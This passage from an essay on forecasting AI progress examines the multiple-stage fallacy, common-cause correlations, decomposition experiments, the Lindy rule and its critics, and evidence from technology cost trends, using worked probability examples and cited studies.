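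### Steps that aren't required

A step belongs in the product only if the outcome requires it, so the first check is whether the outcome could plausibly still happen if the step failed. Silver's list does well, since a candidate who drops out at any stage can't win the nomination. Lists about AI often do worse, because a step may be necessary for one kind of AI but not another.

Forecasters can replace a doubtful step with two cases:

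P(outcome) = P(step succeeds) × P(outcome given success) + P(step fails) × P(outcome given failure)

Suppose a step has a 40% chance of succeeding, and the outcome has a 30% chance if the step succeeds. Treating the step as required gives 0.4 × 0.3, or 12%. If the outcome would still have a 15% chance if the step fails, the total is 0.12 + 0.6 × 0.15, or 21%. The step is strictly required only if the outcome has no chance without it, which makes the last term zero.

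### Later steps that ignore earlier ones

A forecaster can check the conditional probabilities by assuming that the first half of the steps have succeeded, then estimating the chance of the final outcome. If that estimate is much higher than the product of the remaining probabilities, those probabilities probably don't take the earlier successes into account.

Silver's forecast fails this test. His last two stages implied that Trump would still have at most a 25% chance after surviving the first four, when the markets gave him 75%. *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (Jeff Kaufman, 2016) quotes Yudkowsky's explanation that Silver was probably imagining the spring contests using his existing view of Trump, instead of the view he would hold after watching Trump win for months. Yudkowsky thinks that even people who know the rule tend to adjust too little, because imagining a surprise changes their minds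 less than seeing one.

The markets aren't a perfect comparison, because by March bettors knew how Trump had won and who was left to oppose him, which Silver couldn't have known in August. Yudkowsky accepts that a low forecast in August might have been reasonable. If Silver had kept his first four stages at 50% each and given the last two a combined 75%, he would have got 4.7%, about three times his original product.

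Earlier successes matter most when the steps share a common cause that makes them succeed or fail together. For example, a technology might require five steps, and the problem might be easy or hard. If it is easy, each step has a 95% chance of success, and if it is hard, each has a 25% chance. If easy and hard are equally likely, each step has a 60% chance on average.

Multiplying the averages gives 0.6^5, or 7.8%. But the true chance that all five succeed is:

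½ × 0.95^5 + ½ × 0.25^5 = 38.7%

Nearly all of this comes from the easy world, where five successes are common. A forecaster can get the same answer one step at a time by updating, after each success, the probability that the world is easy.

| Step | Chance of an easy world, given the earlier successes | Chance that this step succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 60% |
| 2 | 79% | 80% |
| 3 | 94% | 90% |
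| 4 | 98% | 94% |
| 5 | 99.5% | 95% |

Multiplying the unrounded values in the last column gives 38.7% again. In this example, estimating the fifth step at much below 95% would be a mistake, though 95% may seem odd to someone who has just estimated the first step at 60%.

The size of the error depends on how much the worlds differ and on the number of steps. If the chances were 70% and 50% instead of 95% and 25%, all five steps would succeed 10.0% of the time, close to the plain product of 7.8%. With the original chances and ten steps, the plain product would be 0.6% and the true answer 29.9%, about fifty times higher.

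People who expect AI progress to continue can make the same mistake. They sometimes argue that a slowdown is unlikely because so many things would have to go wrong at once. Suppose progress slows only if five routes all fail, and each route has the same chances of success as the steps above. Multiplying the average chances of failure gives 0.4^5, or 1.0%. But in the hard world each route fails 75% of the time, so the real chance is:

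½ × 0.05^5 + ½ × 0.75^5 = 11.9%

A slowdown is almost twelve times as likely as the simple product implies. A forecaster who corrects the ten-step list for common causes should therefore make the same correction to the argument that something else will always work.

One way to find a common cause is to ask whether learning a single fact would change several of your estimates. For example, if you learned that current AI methods were about to stop improving, you might lower your estimates for investment, chip production and automated research. You could then make one forecast for the case where the methods stall and another for the case where they don't, and average the two, weighting each by the probability of its case.

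Earlier successes don't always make later ones more likely. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes gives the example of a team that notices and fixes three problems, one after another. This is evidence that the team is good at fixing problems, but also that it doesn't prevent them. If the team must prevent the next problem, its record should make us less confident that it will succeed.

### Routes and obstacles that nobody listed

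A forecast can be too low because it leaves out ways of reaching a step, or too high because it leaves out a step that could fail. In both cases, people tend to underestimate how much the omission matters.

*Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1978) tested this with a diagram of reasons why a car might not start. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980), a broader chapter on how people judge risks, summarises the experiment. One group of college students saw six named categories of fault, such as battery and fuel problems, plus "all other problems". Two more groups saw a version without three of the named categories. Everyone estimated how many of every 100 starting failures came from each category on their diagram.

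Students who saw the full diagram put 7.8% of failures under "other". For one of the shorter versions, the missing categories should have raised this share to 46.8%. The share only doubled, so students put about a fifth of the missing failures under "other" and spread the rest over the causes they could see. Professional mechanics with an average of about 15 years' experience did almost as badly.

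In a second experiment, people who saw a shortened diagram also thought the car was less likely to fail at all. The closest equivalent in a timeline forecast is a missing obstacle, which would make AGI look too likely. But people would probably overlook missing routes to success in the same way, and those omissions would make AGI look too unlikely. The experiment doesn't show which omission is more common in AI forecasts.

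One warning sign is a list with no allowance for unlisted possibilities, or with a very small one that nobody has justified. A second person can check the list by writing their own before seeing it. If the new list contains several plausible routes that the first one missed, there are probably more that neither person thought of.

An estimate can reasonably list only one route if the others are very unlikely. Kaufman estimated the chance that cryonics, the practice of freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them, would work for him. His list covered only the route in which future scientists would scan his brain and run it on a computer. Yudkowsky thought it ignored alternatives, but Kaufman had considered physical revival and given it less than a 0.1% chance, because the chemicals that protect frozen tissue are toxic. If that number is right, including physical revival would barely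 change the total.

### Probabilities that stay in the middle

Many people are comfortable assigning a step a probability of 60% or 80%, but not 98%. Yudkowsky thinks this makes long lists of steps misleading, because multiplying enough moderate probabilities always gives a tiny product. Even at 99% each, a hundred steps have only a 37% chance of all succeeding.

You can check a product of probabilities for errors by splitting a step in two. If a step has an 80% chance, two equally likely halves must have about 89% each, because 0.89 × 0.89 is roughly 0.8. A forecaster who gives each half 80% ends up with 64%, even though splitting the step doesn't change its probability. A long list in which no step gets more than about 90% is also suspicious, especially if the later estimates are supposed to assume that the earlier steps succeeded.

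Yudkowsky points out that the market's 75% chance in March of Trump winning the nomination must have meant something like an 80% chance of winning enough delegates and then a 90% chance of getting through the convention. Someone who had read a lot about overconfidence might have refused to say 90%, even though it was a sensible estimate.

The psychological evidence is mixed. In the studies that Slovic and colleagues describe, students and members of the League of Women Voters estimated how many Americans die each year from 41 causes. They overestimated the rare causes and underestimated the common ones, which looks like a pull towards the middle. But in a related experiment, people said which of two causes of death was more common and gave the odds that they were right. They gave extreme odds far too readily.

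| Odds people gave | Success rate those odds imply | Actual success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 to 1 | 99.0% | 73% |
| 1,000 to 1 | 99.9% | 81% |
| 10,000 to 1 | 99.99% | 87% |

People gave odds above 100 to 1 for almost a quarter of all the answers. These people needed more moderate probabilities, which is the opposite of what Yudkowsky's argument suggests.

Both patterns could be real, because estimating a number of deaths is a different task from judging whether your own answer is right. Neither is quite like forecasting a step towards AGI, but the second experiment still shows why a forecaster shouldn't automatically push every step towards 100%. If a forecaster gives each of ten steps a 99% chance when the real chance is 73%, the calculated chance of all ten succeeding is 90% instead of 4%.

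### A number of steps chosen to suit the conclusion

Anyone can lengthen a list of steps by splitting them. "Companies build enough data centres" could be one step, or separate steps for land, permits, power, cooling and chips. Yudkowsky warns that a motivated sceptic will be tempted to add stages. Splitting a step makes no difference to the product if the conditional probabilities are correct, but it lowers the product if the forecaster gives each new step about the same probability as the old ones.

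A forecaster can check a product of probabilities by estimating the same outcome from a short list of steps and a long one. If three broad steps give 30% and ten narrow ones give 2%, at least one set of numbers is wrong. Deciding how the result will be used before calculating it also helps. Kaufman, who says he wanted cryonics to work, chose the probability at which he would sign up for it before he built his model.

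People who want a high probability can do the reverse by listing many ways for something to happen and giving each a small but noticeable chance. A hundred independent routes with a 1% chance each give a 63% chance that at least one will work. If each route deserved only 0.1%, that chance would be under 10%. This reverse multiple-stage fallacy is harder to spot because people often say only that there are "many paths" to AGI, without giving a probability for any of them.

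Tversky and Koehler (1994) found in *Support Theory* that people judge an event more likely when its description is "unpacked" into more specific possibilities. For example, people give death from "heart disease, cancer, or other natural causes" a higher probability than death from "natural causes", even though the two are the same event. Unpacking the alternatives to an event makes the event itself seem less likely.

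One explanation is that people take the researcher's examples as a hint. To test this, Tversky and Koehler had people take the last digit of their phone number and estimate what percentage of couples have that many children. The digit obviously wasn't a hint, but the estimates for the different numbers of children still added up to more than 100%.

The car experiments only partly agree. *Fault Trees* reports that people judged a branch more important when it was split in two, as unpacking would predict, but that adding detail to the whole diagram, or just to some branches, had only small effects. So a longer list won't necessarily change the answer much. The effect probably depends on which parts the author splits and whether the reader sees new categories or just more detail within the old ones.

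Carlson and Yates, in *Disjunction Errors in Qualitative Likelihood Judgment*, found an error in the other direction. People very commonly judged "A or B" to be less likely than one of the two events alone, which it can't be. They answered as if they were averaging the two probabilities. A reader who averages might lower the chance of AGI when someone adds an unlikely route to a likely one, while a reader who responds to unpacking would raise it. The safest check is arithmetic. Adding a route can never lower the chance that at least one will work, and the probabilities of outcomes that exclude each other can't add up to more than 100%.

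### Whether breaking a question into parts helps

People are also bad at estimating the probability of a whole outcome directly, without multiplying the probabilities of its parts. In Bar-Hillel's *On the subjective probability of compound events* (1973), people chose between a gamble on a single event and a gamble on a series of simple events. They judged the probability of the series to be closer to the probabilities of its parts than it was, so they overestimated the chance that all of several events would happen and underestimated the chance that at least one would.

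If each marble is put back after it is drawn, the chance of drawing red seven times in a row from a bag that is 90% red is 0.9^7, or 48%. Someone who focuses on the 90% will probably think the chance is above 50%. The chance of drawing at least one red marble in seven tries from a bag that is 10% red is 52%, but the 10% makes it seem below 50%.

This bias pushes estimates in the opposite direction from the multiple-stage fallacy. People who don't multiply the probabilities tend to judge long chains of requirements too likely, so a detailed story about AGI could be more convincing than it should be. Multiplying corrects this, but it can overcorrect if the probabilities are too low or ignore common causes. Someone who judges a list of alternative routes by intuition alone is likely to make the opposite error and underestimate the chance that at least one of them will work.

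Other experiments have compared direct estimates with estimates built from parts. Armstrong, Denniston and Gordon (1975), in *The Use of the Decomposition Principle in Making Judgments*, gave 151 students questions such as how many packs of Polaroid colour film Americans used in 1970. Some answered directly. Others estimated quantities such as the population, family size, the share of families with cameras and the share of those families with Polaroids, which the researchers then combined.

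Estimating the parts gave significantly better results in 9 of 13 comparisons and worse results in only one. It was especially good at preventing huge errors. On a question about tobacco production, 64% of the direct estimates were wrong by a factor of ten or more, compared with 20% of the estimates built from parts.

A larger study, *Judgmental Decomposition* (MacGregor and Armstrong, 1994), found that this benefit wasn't universal. MacGregor and Armstrong gave 280 people ten questions, six with answers in the millions or billions and four with answers of about 4,000 or less. The table shows the typical factor by which people were wrong on some of these questions, where 1 is a perfect score.

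| Question | Direct estimate | Estimate from parts |
|---|---|---|
| US car accidents per year | 93.3 | 1.9 |
| World wheat production in bushels | 45.7 | 6.9 |
| Circulation of TV Guide | 7.8 | 11.0 |
| Number of US presidents | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Argentine immigrants to the US per year | 4.9 | 46.8 |

Breaking a question into parts improved estimates on five of the six questions with very large answers and worsened them on three of the other four. MacGregor and Armstrong describe the typical gain on those six as about 20-fold, but they subtracted one error factor from the other. Dividing them gives a median improvement of about fourfold, which is still substantial.

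Splitting the immigration question gave people several difficult guesses instead of one, because they were as uncertain about each part as about the total. People's errors on the parts also weren't independent. MacGregor and Armstrong warn that such errors compound, so if two parts are each 20% too high, their product is 44% too high. In a ten-step forecast like the one for 2043, if every probability were 20% too low, the product would be about a ninth of its correct value.

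These experiments used quantities that the researchers could look up, not the chances of events decades away. They suggest that a forecaster should split a question only when the parts are easier to estimate than the whole. Chip production might be easier to estimate, because data on factories and orders are available. The chance that researchers will find a completely new learning method is hard to estimate whether or not it is part of a list.

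### In defence of multiplying

Yudkowsky cited Kaufman's cryonics estimates as an especially bad case of the multiple-stage fallacy. Kaufman replied that his probabilities were already conditional. His estimate of the chance that his cryonics organisation would go out of business assumed that society didn't collapse first. He also thought it fairly unlikely that running his simulated brain would be too expensive, because a world that had reached that stage would probably have very cheap computers.

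Kaufman accepted some of the other criticism. It is hard to imagine that several surprising things have happened and to adjust fully to them, and he thinks this is a reason to take such forecasts less seriously. In his first version, the "other" categories added up to a 75% chance of failure, which he later corrected. As a simple example of the same kind of inconsistency, he describes someone who estimates a 50% chance of war, a 50% chance of war with Russia and a 50% chance of war with China. Those estimates are consistent only if the two wars always happen together.

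Kaufman also argues that two failed examples aren't enough to reject the method. Businesses often use it to predict how many people will complete a series of steps, such as buying something from a website. If 20% of visitors put something in their basket, half of those go to the checkout and 90% of those pay, 9% of visitors will buy something. He says these estimates work fairly well, and much better than guessing the final rate directly.

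This is a good defence of the arithmetic, but website sales are an unusually favourable case. A shop can measure what fraction of the people who reach the checkout then pay, so its probabilities are already conditional. It also gets new data every day. AGI forecasters don't have thousands of comparable attempts from which to measure how often each step succeeds.

Byrnes jokes about a "multiple stage fallacy fallacy", the mistaken belief that multiplying conditional probabilities is itself an error. He thinks Yudkowsky identified real errors, mainly treating optional steps as required and estimating conditional probabilities poorly, but that some readers remember only the fallacy's name. Pointing out that a forecast has ten stages is a criticism only if you can say which stage is wrong.

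The forecaster Nuño Sempere has a related complaint about discussions of whether AI will cause a catastrophe. Joe Carlsmith had estimated this risk by multiplying conditional probabilities, and Nate Soares had argued that the method was biased towards low answers. In *My highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk from artificial intelligence*, Sempere says he felt social pressure to treat the bias as settled. When the product is low, he would give some probability to the method being biased and some to the outcome really being unlikely because it needs several things to happen.

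Sempere also suggests separating the probability a model gives from the probability that the model is roughly right. Suppose a list of steps gives an outcome a 1% chance. A forecaster is 70% sure that the list is sound, and would give the outcome a 20% chance if it is not. Her overall estimate should be 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.2, or 6.7%. Almost all of that figure comes from the chance that the list is wrong, so refining the individual steps would hardly change her answer.

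## Deciding whether continued growth should be the null hypothesis

A forecaster who starts from an exponential trend instead of a list of steps needs some reason to expect the trend to last long enough to matter, since every exponential ends eventually.

### The case for assuming that a trend continues

In his Astral Codex Ten essay on sigmoids, Scott Alexander asks anyone who predicts a slowdown to model what drives AI progress. An epidemiologist who knows how fast a disease spreads and how many people can catch it can estimate when cases will level off, and a good engineer could have worked out the top speed of a particular type of jet engine. For AI, such a model would need to cover the growth of data centres and the progress of algorithms, and its author should be able to explain where existing models go wrong. Anyone without such a model is treating AI as a black box, and Alexander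 thinks they should use the Lindy rule and expect the trend to continue for about as long as it has already lasted.

He explains the rule with two geysers. Suppose you know nothing about geysers and walk past one that, according to its sign, last erupted 100,000 years ago. If it erupted within the next hour, you would have arrived in roughly the last billionth of the gap between eruptions, an absurd coincidence. If another geyser erupted ten minutes ago, an eruption within the next hour seems likely, and the rule gives it an 86% chance.

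Alexander dates the current era of AI progress from 2019, so the trend was seven years old when he wrote. The rule gives the trend a 22% chance of ending within two years.

This is a good answer to people who say only that all exponentials become sigmoids. That is true of every exponential trend throughout its life, so it can't help anyone choose between a slowdown in 2027 and one in 2060. But many sceptics don't fit either of Alexander's options, because they understand some of the drivers of AI progress and not others. Someone might have a good estimate of when chip production will hold AI back but no idea how fast algorithms will improve. They shouldn't ignore what they know about chips and rely only on the trend's age.

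### Deriving the Lindy rule

Alexander's version of the rule matches one that Princeton astrophysicist J. Richard Gott published in *Implications of the Copernican principle for our future prospects* (Nature, 1993). The Copernican principle is the idea that an observer's position isn't special. Gott applied it to time. If you come across something at a random moment, you are equally likely to be seeing it at any point in its life.

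Futility Closet's *The Copernicus Method* (2012) describes Gott's best-known example, the Berlin Wall, which was eight years old when he made his prediction. Gott reasoned that he had a 50% chance of seeing the wall in the middle half of its life. If he was at the start of that period, a quarter of the wall's life had passed and it had 24 years left, three times its age. If he was at the end, three quarters had passed and it had two years and eight months left, a third of its age. He therefore gave a 50% chance that the wall's remaining life would fall between those two figures. The wall came down about 20 years later, in 1989.

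The same reasoning explains the formula given earlier for the wait until a new paradigm. Suppose a trend has lasted t years. It will last at least another s years only if the fraction of its life that has already passed is no more than t/(t + s). If that fraction is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, the chance that it is below any number x is simply x. So:

P(lasts at least s more years) = t/(t + s)

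Under the rule, a seven-year trend has a 7/9, or 78%, chance of lasting two more years, which leaves Alexander's 22% chance that it ends sooner. Crooked Timber's *Against the Copernicans* (2007), a post written against the rule, gives the formula for a range: the chance that something lasts another a to b times its current age is 1/(a + 1) − 1/(b + 1). With a = 1/3 and b = 3, this gives Gott's 50% for the wall.

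Setting s equal to t gives a 50% chance, so a trend's current age is the median of its remaining life. The mean is infinite, because the rule leaves a small chance of enormously long lives. Capping remaining life at 100 years gives a seven-year-old trend a mean of 19 more years. Capping it at a million years gives 83, and the mean keeps growing as the cap rises. When Alexander writes that the AI trend should continue for seven more years "on average", he is giving the median.

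The rule also implies that the longer a trend has lasted, the less likely it is to end in the next year. A seven-year trend has a 1 in 8 chance of ending within a year, while a 20-year trend has a 1 in 21 chance. Some things do follow this pattern. *Longevity is the key factor in the search for technosignatures* (2021), a paper on how long signs of alien technology might last, notes that many innovations fail early, but widely adopted ones tend to survive. Other things have a constant risk of ending, or a risk that rises with age, as it does for people and for trends approaching a physical limit.

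### Testing the rule on plays, politicians and dogs

Gott (2007), in *Longevity of the Human Spaceflight Program*, reports how his predictions turned out. When his 1993 paper appeared, 44 plays and musicals were running in and around Broadway. By 2007, 40 had closed, all within the range he had given a 95% chance. He made the same kind of prediction for the 313 world leaders in power that day. It could be checked for 312 of them and was correct for 295, or 94.6%.

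These results are less impressive than they sound, because the 95% range for how much longer a thing will last runs from 1/39 of its current age to 39 times that age. Bill Clinton had been president for 127 days, so the range for his remaining time in office was three days to more than 13 years. Gott then used the constitutional rules and the history of earlier presidents to narrow this to between 226 and 2,796 more days, and Clinton stayed for 2,795 more.

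The physicist Caves (2008), in *Predicting future duration from present age*, accepts that a random observer has an even chance of arriving in the first half of a thing's life. But he argues that this stops being useful once you know the thing's age. You should then ask how long such things usually last, and rule out any lifespan shorter than the present age:

P(lasts at least s more years) = (share that last at least t + s years) / (share that last at least t years)

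If 40% of trends last at least seven years and 30% last at least nine, a seven-year trend has a 75% chance of lasting two more. Calculations like this agree with Gott's rule at every age only if the share of trends that survive to a given age is proportional to 1/age, so that half as many reach 20 years as reach ten, and half as many reach 40 as reach 20. Trends that follow this pattern have no typical lifespan. Caves concludes that the rule is the best available only when you can't identify any time scale that matters.

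Dogs do have a typical lifespan, so in 1999 Caves collected the ages of 24 dogs owned by people in his department. Six were over ten. He offered to bet Gott $1,000 on each of the six, at odds of 2 to 1 in Gott's favour, that it wouldn't live to twice its age. Gott's rule gave each dog an even chance of doing so, so he could expect to win $3,000. Gott declined, and has argued that the oldest dogs were special by definition and that the rule applies to a dog picked at random from the whole group. Caves checked in 2008 and found that he would have won all six bets.

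Gott gives a similar exception himself. He wouldn't use the rule at a wedding to predict how long the marriage will last, because the guests are there to see it begin.

The AI trend falls between the geyser and the dogs. It has no known lifespan, but some of its time scales are known. As Wiblin pointed out, AI companies can't keep increasing their share of the world's chips much beyond 2030, and the trend's age doesn't reflect that limit. Caves's earlier paper with the same main title, *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age*, suggests a way to include such knowledge. He blends a risk that falls with age, as in Gott's rule, with a constant risk based on a known time scale. The exact blend requires judgement, but he argues that forecasters should include whatever time scales they can find.

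### How far the 22% depends on its assumptions

The result depends heavily on the trend's starting date. Alexander uses 2019, but METR's time horizon began doubling faster in 2024. Someone forecasting that faster trend could say it was only two years old in 2026. Its chance of ending within two years would then be 2/4, or 50%.

The result also depends on how quickly the share of surviving trends falls with age. Alexander assumes a Pareto distribution, a family of curves with many short lives and a few very long ones, and he admits he doesn't know what that means for AI. The general form is:

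P(lasts at least s more years) = (t/(t + s))^k

Gott's rule has k = 1. A larger k makes the distribution steeper, so long lives are rarer. *Technosignatures longevity and Lindy's law* (2024) shows that a version of the rule in which the mean remaining life is proportional to the present age requires a steeper distribution than Gott's. The mean remaining life equals the present age when k = 2. So if "about as long again" describes the mean instead of the median, a seven-year trend has a 40% chance of ending within two years.

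The last column of this table uses 28 months, which is how long the time horizon would take to grow from 16 hours to a working year at its recent pace.

| Start of trend | k | Chance it ends within two years | Chance it lasts 28 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 1 | 22% | 75% |
| 2019 | 2 | 40% | 56% |
| 2024 | 1 | 50% | 46% |
| 2024 | 2 | 75% | 21% |

The rule gives no reason to prefer one row over another. The 2019 date makes sense for the broad claim that AI keeps improving exponentially at some rate, while the 2024 date makes sense for the narrower claim that the horizon keeps doubling every four months. People can easily conflate the two claims, combining the long track record of the first with the short doubling time of the second.

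The rule estimates when a trend will change, so its percentages also include speed-ups, like the one in 2024. If a forecaster thinks a quarter of changes are speed-ups, a 50% chance of a change means a 37.5% chance of a slowdown. Accounting for chip shortages might raise that figure, and accounting for AI's help with its own research might lower it.

Another problem is that people write about the AI trend because it has been unusually fast and regular, and part of any extreme record is usually luck. Suppose the typical measure of AI ability doubles once a year, a famous one has doubled three times a year, and half of the variation between measures is noise. The best guess for the famous measure's underlying rate is then two doublings a year. This kind of slowdown can happen even if nothing goes wrong, and the Lindy rule doesn't account for it.

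Finally, a trend can continue without leading to what the forecaster cares about. Processor clock speeds stalled while other measures of computing power kept growing, so whether computers stopped improving depended on the measure. The same may be happening in METR's results, where AI systems improved on tasks with checkable answers but not on work that needs judgement. The Lindy rule applies equally well to a rising trend and a flat one, so forecasters can't use it to decide which matters more for AGI.

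### Who has the burden of proof

Alexander puts the burden of proof on people who predict a slowdown. The philosopher Thorstad, in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, puts it on people who predict an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve themselves at an accelerating rate until they far exceed human intelligence. He grants for the sake of argument that AI may approach human ability, but he thinks the claim that accelerating growth will follow is extraordinary and needs correspondingly strong evidence.

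His main historical example is world population, which grew from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975. A well-known 1960 model fitted a curve in which population would become infinite by 2026. In 2019, the UN projected that population would level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

Thorstad also gives general reasons to expect growth to slow. Good ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. In the 1950s, every billion inflation-adjusted dollars of drug research led to more than forty approved drugs, but by the 2000s it led to less than one. A single bottleneck can hold up a whole process, and physical limits eventually apply. He also argues that intelligence grows more slowly than the computing power behind it. The number of transistors on the best chips rose 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more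 intelligent. In chess, Go, weather prediction and other areas, exponential increases in computing power led to roughly linear gains.

One of Thorstad's examples supports both sides. Between 1971 and 2014, research on computer chips became 18 times less productive, yet Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, continued because companies spent far more on research. Someone who knew in 1971 how much research productivity would fall might have predicted an early end to the trend and been wrong for more than forty years. Thorstad argues that the extra spending couldn't go on forever, and he cites forecasters who think Moore's law is ending or has already ended. Forecasters could reasonably draw opposite lessons from this example, depending on whether they are asking about the next few years or the next century.

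The length of the forecast also explains much of the apparent conflict between Thorstad and Alexander. Under Gott's version of the rule, a seven-year trend has a 78% chance of lasting another two years, but only a 26% chance of lasting another 20 and a 12% chance of lasting another 50. So under the Lindy rule, anyone who predicts that a trend will last much longer than it already has bears the burden of proof. Even if the AI trend continues unchanged, that is ordinary exponential growth. An intelligence explosion usually means that the growth rate itself rises, and a record of steady growth doesn't directly support that.

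A forecaster who rejects an intelligence explosion can still expect AI to do year-long projects by 2030, because steady growth may be enough to get there. Thorstad notes that intelligence would take 20 years to grow a thousandfold if it doubled every two years. METR's time horizon would grow that much in 40 months at its recent rate, although, as Thorstad would insist, time horizon isn't the same as intelligence.

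In one online discussion, a defender of simple extrapolation argued that people who study the drivers of a trend tend to overestimate the obstacles. They are often right that a particular driver will run out, but another then takes over, and the overall trend continues as a series of stacked S-curves. Because analysts can see the obstacles in advance but not the replacements, a careful analysis of drivers can produce worse forecasts than simply extending the trend line.

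Another participant objected by asking which trends this applied to, and pointed out that anyone who extrapolated Spain's economic growth in 2009 would have got the next ten years wrong. When someone claimed that predicting an end to exponential population growth had a notoriously bad record, another replied that the growth rate had peaked about 60 years ago. The world has since added roughly a billion people every 12 years, which is closer to linear than exponential growth. Another critic observed that a stack of S-curves can have long flat sections between the rises, and mentioned the "AI winters", when funding and interest collapsed. Someone replied that the winters are hard to see on a graph of computer chess performance.

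Another participant agreed that nearly everything is an S-curve in the end, but warned that the inflection point is extremely hard to predict. As with the infection in the town of 1,000 people, one can learn very little from early data about where growth will level off.

That is a good reason not to infer a ceiling from a graph of early data. The ceiling could still be low, though, and a forecaster who knows of a physical or economic limit can use it without fitting a curve. The defender of extrapolation gives a reasonable explanation of why simple trends might beat detailed analysis, but the dispute about Spain and population shows that whether they do depends on the kind of trend. The closest comparison for AI is other technologies, where researchers have tested many forecasts.

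### How well trends have predicted other technologies

*Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) tests several formulas for forecasting costs, using cost and production data for 62 technologies, from chemicals to computer memory, with 10 to 39 years of data for each. It fits each formula to the data available at various past dates and compares the forecasts with what happened. The paper's version of Moore's law assumes that costs fall exponentially with time. Wright's law assumes that costs fall by a fixed percentage each time the total amount ever produced doubles. Wright's law forecast costs best, with Moore's law close behind.

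The square root of the logarithmic error rose by about 0.025 for each extra year, so the error itself grew faster the further ahead the researchers looked. Using data up to 2009, they forecast that electricity from home solar panels would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with an expected error of about a factor of two either way. For 2030 they forecast 2 cents, with an expected error of about a factor of five. One formula that combined time and production fitted the past well but forecast so badly that they dropped it. Adding parameters to a trend to make it bend in the right place can likewise make its forecasts worse.

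Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, tested a similar method on 53 technologies. Each year, the logarithm of a technology's cost changes by an average amount plus a random shock, and the shocks accumulate. They forecast up to 20 years ahead using only the previous five years of changes, which gave them 6,391 forecasts to check. If m is the number of yearly changes used and h is the number of years ahead, the basic model predicts:

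average squared error = K² × (m − 1)/(m − 3) × (h + h²/m)

Here K is the size of a typical yearly shock. The h term comes from future shocks, and the h²/m term comes from not knowing the true average rate. The table gives the square root of the result, as a multiple of K.

| Years ahead | Error with 5 past changes | Error with 20 past changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 4.5 | 2.6 |
| 10 | 7.7 | 4.1 |
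| 20 | 14.1 | 6.7 |

For transistors, costs fell by about 39% a year and K was 0.24. With 20 past changes, a ten-year forecast would predict a roughly 150-fold fall in cost, with a typical error of a factor of 2.7, which is large but still tiny compared with the predicted change. For aluminium, costs fell by about 2% a year and K was 0.08. The predicted fall over ten years is 18% and the typical error is about 40%, so even the direction of change is uncertain. Real errors were somewhat larger than the basic formula implies because good and bad years tend to cluster, and Farmer and Lafond had to adjust for this to match the data.

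Farmer and Lafond found clear cases of trends changing, but these were too few and too small to make forecasting useless. For solar panels, they estimated about a 5% chance that prices in 2030 would be no lower than in 2013. They also point out that experts don't necessarily do better. For several decades, experts' forecasts of the cost of American nuclear power were consistently too low by a factor of about three. They still recommend using expert opinion alongside trends, partly because you can judge how much to trust a trend from its past errors, which is hard to do for an expert.

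This is the best evidence for using trends as a default, but it is limited by how the technologies were selected. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 that showed no statistically significant improvement, including nuclear power, crude oil and maize. They judged this from each technology's whole record, which a forecaster at the time wouldn't have had. A technology that improved for a few years and then got worse could easily have been left out. Their results therefore apply better to technologies that kept improving overall than to all technologies that once looked promising.

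AI is also improving much faster than anything in their data. The fastest-improving technology was DNA sequencing, whose cost more than halved each year, while a quantity that doubles every four months grows eightfold in a year. Technologies that improved faster also had larger shocks. All these studies measured cost, which has natural units, whereas METR's horizon measures ability on a chosen set of tasks. Nobody has tested 50 comparable measures of ability in the same way.

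Moore's law and Wright's law also give different forecasts for what would happen if AI companies stopped expanding. The forecasts are the same when production grows exponentially, and Nagy and colleagues found that production nearly always grew this way. Suppose yearly production doubles every year and each doubling of total production cuts costs by 20%. Costs then fall by 20% a year under either law. If yearly production stops growing, total production takes two years to double and another four to double again. After six years, Moore's law predicts costs at 26% of their starting level and Wright's law predicts 64%.

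Nagy and colleagues note that production rarely fell much in their data, so they had few cases that could show which law is more accurate. The record of successful extrapolation comes almost entirely from industries that kept growing. If computing power, spending and research staff stop growing exponentially, a forecaster can't use that record to argue that AI will keep improving anyway.

Checking one law against the other won't reveal this kind of error. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that the two usually miss in the same direction and by similar amounts. The agreement between AI Futures' three trends could likewise be less reassuring than it looks, because time horizons, programmer speed-ups and AI revenue probably all depend on the same growth in computing power.

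A trend can also break by speeding up. *From Sputnik to Starship*, a study of orbital launch costs, finds that costs closely follow Wright's law but began to fall faster with each doubling of cumulative mass launched around 2010. It projects a drop from about $3,800 per kilogram today to $300 in 2040 if the mass sent to orbit keeps growing at its recent rate of 13.3% a year. A forecaster who used the slope from before 2010 would have been too pessimistic.

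### Trends that people expected to stop, and trends that did

Alexander collects examples of forecasters who predicted a levelling-off too early. In successive editions of its annual outlook, the International Energy Agency projected that additions of solar power would stay flat or fall slightly, while actual additions kept growing at about the same rate. Similarly, the UN kept projecting that declines in countries' birth rates would slow, but the declines kept going. Both organizations repeated the mistake for years, which suggests they trusted their idea of a sensible stopping point more than their own track record. His third example is a sigmoid fitted to METR's data in early 2026, which later models soon overtook.

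Alexander chose these cases because they are embarrassing, so they can't show how often such forecasts fail. Even in these cases, the forecasters had a sound reason to expect the trend to level off eventually. Birth rates can't fall below zero, and Alexander thinks South Korea's decline may have ended in 2025. Their mistake was to assume the limit was close.

Alexander's essay also includes a trend that stopped. The airspeed record rose through three or four generations of engine, each replacing the last as it reached its limits, as a defender of stacked S-curves would expect. Then the record stalled at about 3,500 km/h. Alexander thinks nobody had enough economic or political reason to develop the next technology. Nuclear power also disappointed. The first commercial plant opened in 1956, within two years of the first practical use of solar panels. Farmer and Lafond report that nuclear electricity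 generally became two or three times as expensive, while solar panels became about 2,300 times cheaper. Coal prices have shown no clear trend in 150 years.

The airspeed trend ended for lack of demand for the next technology. Lack of demand can't explain an AI slowdown while companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year to prevent one, but it could explain a slowdown after investors lose confidence. It is useful for forecasters to ask whether whatever has kept a trend going would still be there after the current method runs out, as it was for solar power in the 2010s but not for faster aircraft.

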